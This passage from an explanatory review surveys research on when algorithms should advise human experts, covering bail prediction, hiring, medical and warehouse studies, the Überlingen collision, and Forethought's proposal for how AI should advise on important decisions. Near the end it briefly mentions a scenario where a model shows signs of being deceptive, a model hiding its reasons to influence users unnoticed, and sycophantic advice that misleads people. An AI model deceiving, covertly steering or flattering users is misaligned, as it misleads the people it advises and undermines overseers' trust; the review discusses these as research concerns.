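| At random times | 58.4% | 0.77 | 0.755 |
| When the policy chose | 74.1% | 0.81 | 0.781 |
| Only when the algorithm was in fact more accurate | 100% | 0.79 | 0.825 |

The trained policy gave advice in 37% of cases, yet people who used it did slightly better than people who always saw the advice. The last row shows what a perfect policy could achieve. No real system could match that result, because it relied on knowing the outcomes, but it shows that people and the algorithm together had enough information to do clearly better than the algorithm alone.

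People gave advice much more weight when they saw it only some of the time. Among those who received it at random, those who got it less often gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice and stop responding to it.

Selective advice also preserved people's use of zero-risk predictions, which they made well. Without advice, they predicted zero risk for about one defendant in ten, and these predictions were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did. Those who used the trained policy still predicted zero 11% of the time.

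The policy improved the score, but people using it missed more of the defendants who broke the terms. If a predicted risk above 30% counts as high, they missed 51% of these defendants, compared with 42% for people who always saw the advice. They wrongly classed 23% of the defendants who kept the terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw the advice. A likely reason is that about 70% of defendants kept the terms, so the policy would have learned to show advice mainly when the algorithm's estimate was lower than the person's. A court that worries most about missed offenders might prefer to show the advice every time. The participants were also lay people, and a judge's own prediction might contain information that would change when the policy should show advice.

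### When an expert is afraid to override a machine

Withholding advice may also help an expert who expects to be blamed for overruling it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a choice between a safe action and a risky one, such as detaining or releasing a defendant. Let n be the cost of detaining someone needlessly and f the cost of releasing someone who then reoffends or misses court. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost down should release a defendant whenever the risk is no higher than:

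n/(n + f)

Now suppose that a failure costs her an extra amount, e, if she released the defendant against a recommendation to detain. When the tool recommends detention, she will release only if the risk is no higher than:

n/(n + f + e)

If all three costs are equal, her limit falls from 50% to 33%. She will detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 40%, although she would have released him without the recommendation. The recommendation has made her ignore what she knows about the case. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations this makes her decisions worse than they would be without any recommendation.

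They suggest that the tool should recommend detention less often than it would for a judge without this fear, and should make no recommendation when it is unsure. If it shows risk scores, it should withhold those between a lower and an upper limit. A score in that range is little help in deciding which action is better, but it can still frighten the judge into making the cautious choice.

In one of their examples, a defendant's risk of failure is the average of two figures, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The judge knows one and the tool has the other. With n, f and e all equal, the judge makes the wrong decision in 37.5% of cases without the tool. If she saw every score and had no fear of overriding it, she would be wrong in 33.3%. With that fear, she is wrong in 34.9%. If the tool withholds every score between 40% and 60%, her error rate drops to about 34%, which undoes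 roughly half of the increase caused by her fear. For a judge without that fear, withholding the same scores would raise the error rate from 33.3% to 33.6%, because she would lose information she would have used well.

The rule requires the designer to know roughly how afraid the expert is. It also assumes that withholding a score frees her from blame, but she may still worry if she can guess that a missing score means a risk of around 50%.

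A later paper by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested withholding advice in an online experiment. Participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms, each built on a different assumption about when people follow advice. The most successful algorithm was designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without advice and better than the best algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that designers should train such systems on the mistakes people make as well as on what distinguishes good applicants from bad ones.

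### Advisers fitted to one expert

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, go further and fit the adviser to an individual. Their method takes into account that the expert may reject good advice and that every disagreement takes up her time. Let p and q again be her and the program's chances of being right, and a the chance that she will accept its advice. Let c be the cost of dealing with a disagreement, as a share of the cost of an error. If all errors are equally bad, the program should contradict her only when:

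a × (q − p) > c

Suppose a program calculates an 80% chance that it is right and a 20% chance that the expert is, and a disagreement does a tenth as much harm as an error. If she would accept the advice half the time, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This is more than the 0.1 lost by disagreeing, so the program should give its advice. If she is so sure of herself that she would accept it only 10% of the time, the gain is 0.06, which is too small to justify the disagreement.

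Their algorithm, TeamRules, works as follows:

1. The expert decides a set of practice cases, says how confident she is in each, and then accepts or rejects a general program's advice.
2. The algorithm uses her answers to estimate how likely she is to accept advice, given her own confidence and the program's.
3. Starting with no rules, it adds, removes and replaces simple rules for giving advice, looking for a set that minimises the total cost of errors and disagreements.
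4. In a new case, it offers a rule's advice, along with how often that rule has been right, only if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on data about heart disease, loan applications and staff leaving a company, using simulated experts with various weaknesses. They compared it with a conventional adviser, trained to be as accurate as possible and to advise on every case. The conventional adviser often left the expert worse off once the researchers counted her time, even when it was more accurate than she was. TeamRules usually helped, and where it couldn't, it mostly avoided doing harm.

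In one simulation, a heart specialist was right about 90% of men and 60% of women but was 97.5% confident about everyone. Most of the patients were men, but 65% of the advice from TeamRules concerned women. It chose rules for women accurate enough to overcome the specialist's confidence. The specialist was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as to accept the conventional adviser's.

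In another simulation, missing a case of heart disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. TeamRules corrected 71% of the expert's missed diagnoses in younger patients, compared with 49% for the conventional adviser. TeamRules also caused so many false alarms that total errors rose by 18%, though the conventional adviser raised them by 41%.

These results come from experts who behaved much as the method assumes. A real specialist might change how she responds once she realises that the program gives advice only when it predicts she is wrong. When Wolczynski and colleagues made the estimates of the expert's behaviour less accurate, the benefit shrank. The method also needs practice cases with known answers, which a judge or a chief executive may not have.

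### Recommendations that allow for partial compliance

The methods described so far treat each decision separately. When one decision leads to another, an expert who follows only some of the advice can end up worse off than if she had followed none. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026) work out what to recommend to such an expert.

In a version of their simplest example, a doctor's usual treatment is worth 50 points to a patient. A new treatment is worth 55 if she manages it in the new way, but −45 if she starts it and then falls back on her old habits. The best plan is to start the new treatment and manage it in the new way. Suppose she follows each recommendation 90% of the time. The patient can then expect:

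0.9 × (0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × −45) + 0.1 × 50 = 45.5

This is worse than the 50 points the patient would have got if she had ignored the program. If she follows half of the recommendations, the result falls to 27.5. The program should recommend the new treatment only if she follows its advice more than 95% of the time, and otherwise it should recommend the usual one.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that the expert follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what she has always done. Their method picks the recommendation with the best average result, allowing for the chance that she ignores later ones. They prove that this never leaves her worse off than her usual practice. In a simulation about when to repair a machine, advice designed for full compliance lost up to 13% of the achievable return when compliance was lower, but lost nothing when it was 88% or higher.

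If the decisions are independent, as when a radiologist reads different patients' scans, partial compliance reduces the benefit of advice but doesn't change the best recommendation. The method also treats the expert's deviations as random or hostile. A doctor who departs from the plan because she has noticed something about the patient may improve the result, and a program given only her compliance rate can't account for that.

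A warehouse study suggests that anticipating deviations when giving advice can work in practice. Sun and colleagues (2022), cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, studied the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, whose software recommends box sizes to packers. Packers sometimes chose a smaller box because they could see that an item would fold or squash, which the software did not account for. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders where packers were likely to overrule them. Packers then deviated 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

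Advice of this kind can mislead an expert who takes it at face value. A doctor who sees the program recommend the usual treatment may conclude that the new one is inferior, when the program has only predicted that she won't manage it properly. She would learn more if the program told her that the new treatment is better as long as she can commit to the follow-up. She could then also correct the program if its prediction about her was wrong.

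### Asking the expert for what she knows

Another option is to let the expert advise the algorithm. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, with the expert supplying only an adjustment for information the algorithm lacks. Her adjustment can help even if her own forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's.

An expert who reports only an adjustment to an algorithm's forecast, instead of a full forecast of her own, leaves out her errors about facts the algorithm already handles. Suppose a shop manager knows about promotions that typically raise or lower weekly sales by 10 units. When she makes a full forecast, she misjudges the past sales figures by about 15 units and the effect of the promotion by about 5. Her forecast alone doesn't show how much of the difference between it and the algorithm's forecast comes from the promotion, so the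 algorithm has to discount that difference heavily. Even with the best weighting, its estimate of the promotion's effect will be off by about 8.5 units. If she reports only her adjustment for the promotion, that error falls to about 4.5.

Ibrahim and colleagues show that asking for an adjustment instead of a full forecast has no advantage when people use the public data with perfect consistency. The advantage also shrinks as people judge their own side information more erratically. If the manager misjudged promotions by 20 units instead of 5, the errors would be about 9.3 units with a full forecast and 8.9 with an adjustment. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

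To give a sensible adjustment, the expert has to know which facts the algorithm uses, and feature transparency is meant to provide this information. She also has to answer honestly. When the algorithm makes the final forecast, she has a reason to exaggerate, like the division manager who wanted a bigger budget. For example, she may double her adjustment if she thinks the algorithm will halve it.

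### Taking away the expert's discretion

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two stations, told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued instructions for the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The cargo crew followed their system and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

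The Russian crew had only seconds to choose whether to obey the controller or the system. German investigators found that the international and national rules on such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, later made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

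The case for removing discretion is unusually strong here. The two systems exchange signals to make sure that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, so they have information that the controller lacked. The crew has no time to ask for reasons. An instruction to climb is safe only if the other aircraft doesn't also climb, so it is dangerous for only one crew to comply. If each crew independently followed its system 90% of the time, only one would comply in 18% of encounters.

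Few of the decisions described in earlier sections have these features. A judge has time to think, the risk score doesn't depend on what another judge does, and some judges have useful information that the score leaves out. The aviation rule also keeps an exception for danger to the aircraft, because a pilot may know about something the system can't detect, such as damage to a wing. An exception limited to specific facts preserves the most valuable overrides, but it works only if people don't use it for ordinary disagreement.

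### Advice on important decisions

When a chief executive asks a language model about a one-off decision, the model has no record of similar cases from which to learn when to offer advice. In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes how a model should behave in such cases. The proposal includes draft text for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should act.

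Under the draft, a model should find out about the user's situation before giving advice, and give a clear recommendation once it has enough context. If the decision is unusually important, the model should point this out and ask whether the user is deciding too quickly, alone, or with too little information. It should suggest options the user hasn't considered and mention biases that might affect anyone in the same position. It should disagree openly and briefly, then help with what the user decides unless that would cause serious harm. If it raises an ethical consideration the user didn't ask about, it should say so.

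Forethought's main reason is that people increasingly ask AI systems for advice, and may come to depend on them if AI speeds up technological change. Forethought wrote several scenarios and compared the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the answers it hoped for. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team finds signs, but no proof, that a new model is deceptive. Rivals are rumoured to be close behind and not pausing. The models mostly analysed the strategic situation in detail and seldom questioned how the executive was making the decision. Forethought's preferred answer suggests a 90-day pause with criteria for ending it, contacting the rivals to check the rumours, and deciding in advance what evidence would justify stopping. It also warns that people tend to overrate their own company's safety culture.

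This answer addresses both conditions for listening. The warning about bias gives the executive a reason to doubt their judgement, and the questions bring out information that either side may lack. But a short message isn't enough to establish whether this executive is overconfident, and a leader who has already consulted the board and outside auditors would learn little from advice to consult them. The draft allows for this with an instruction to answer a clear question directly when the model has enough context.

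Forethought worries that the behaviour could seem preachy or annoying, and that a model which hides its reasons could influence users without their noticing. It suggests that the model raise such points mainly when the stakes are high and be open about them. In another scenario, an executive at OpenAI asks how to divide computing power between teams. In the preferred answer, the model leans towards giving more to AI safety research and says that this is partly for the benefit of society rather than the company's immediate priorities. Knowing this, the executive can discount the advice, but it could still be wrong. If leaders at many companies consult the same model, a mistake in its view of what benefits society could affect all their decisions at once.

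The proposal is tentative. The author spent a couple of days on it and judged the answers by their own preferences, so it offers no evidence that people who received the preferred answers would make better decisions. One of its tests is whether the user would thank the model for questioning how they had framed the problem, "either now or in hindsight". Gratitude may be a poor test, because research on sycophancy suggests that people also like answers that mislead them, and someone whom the model has talked into a mistake may stay grateful for years.

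Advice can become more persuasive without becoming better. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw the algorithm's estimates at random times adopted them exactly in 68% of the cases where they had first given a different figure, compared with 31% for people who always saw them. Both groups got their estimates from the same algorithm, and the group that accepted them more often made slightly less accurate predictions overall. A developer who chose between the two arrangements by how often people accepted the advice would have picked the worse one.
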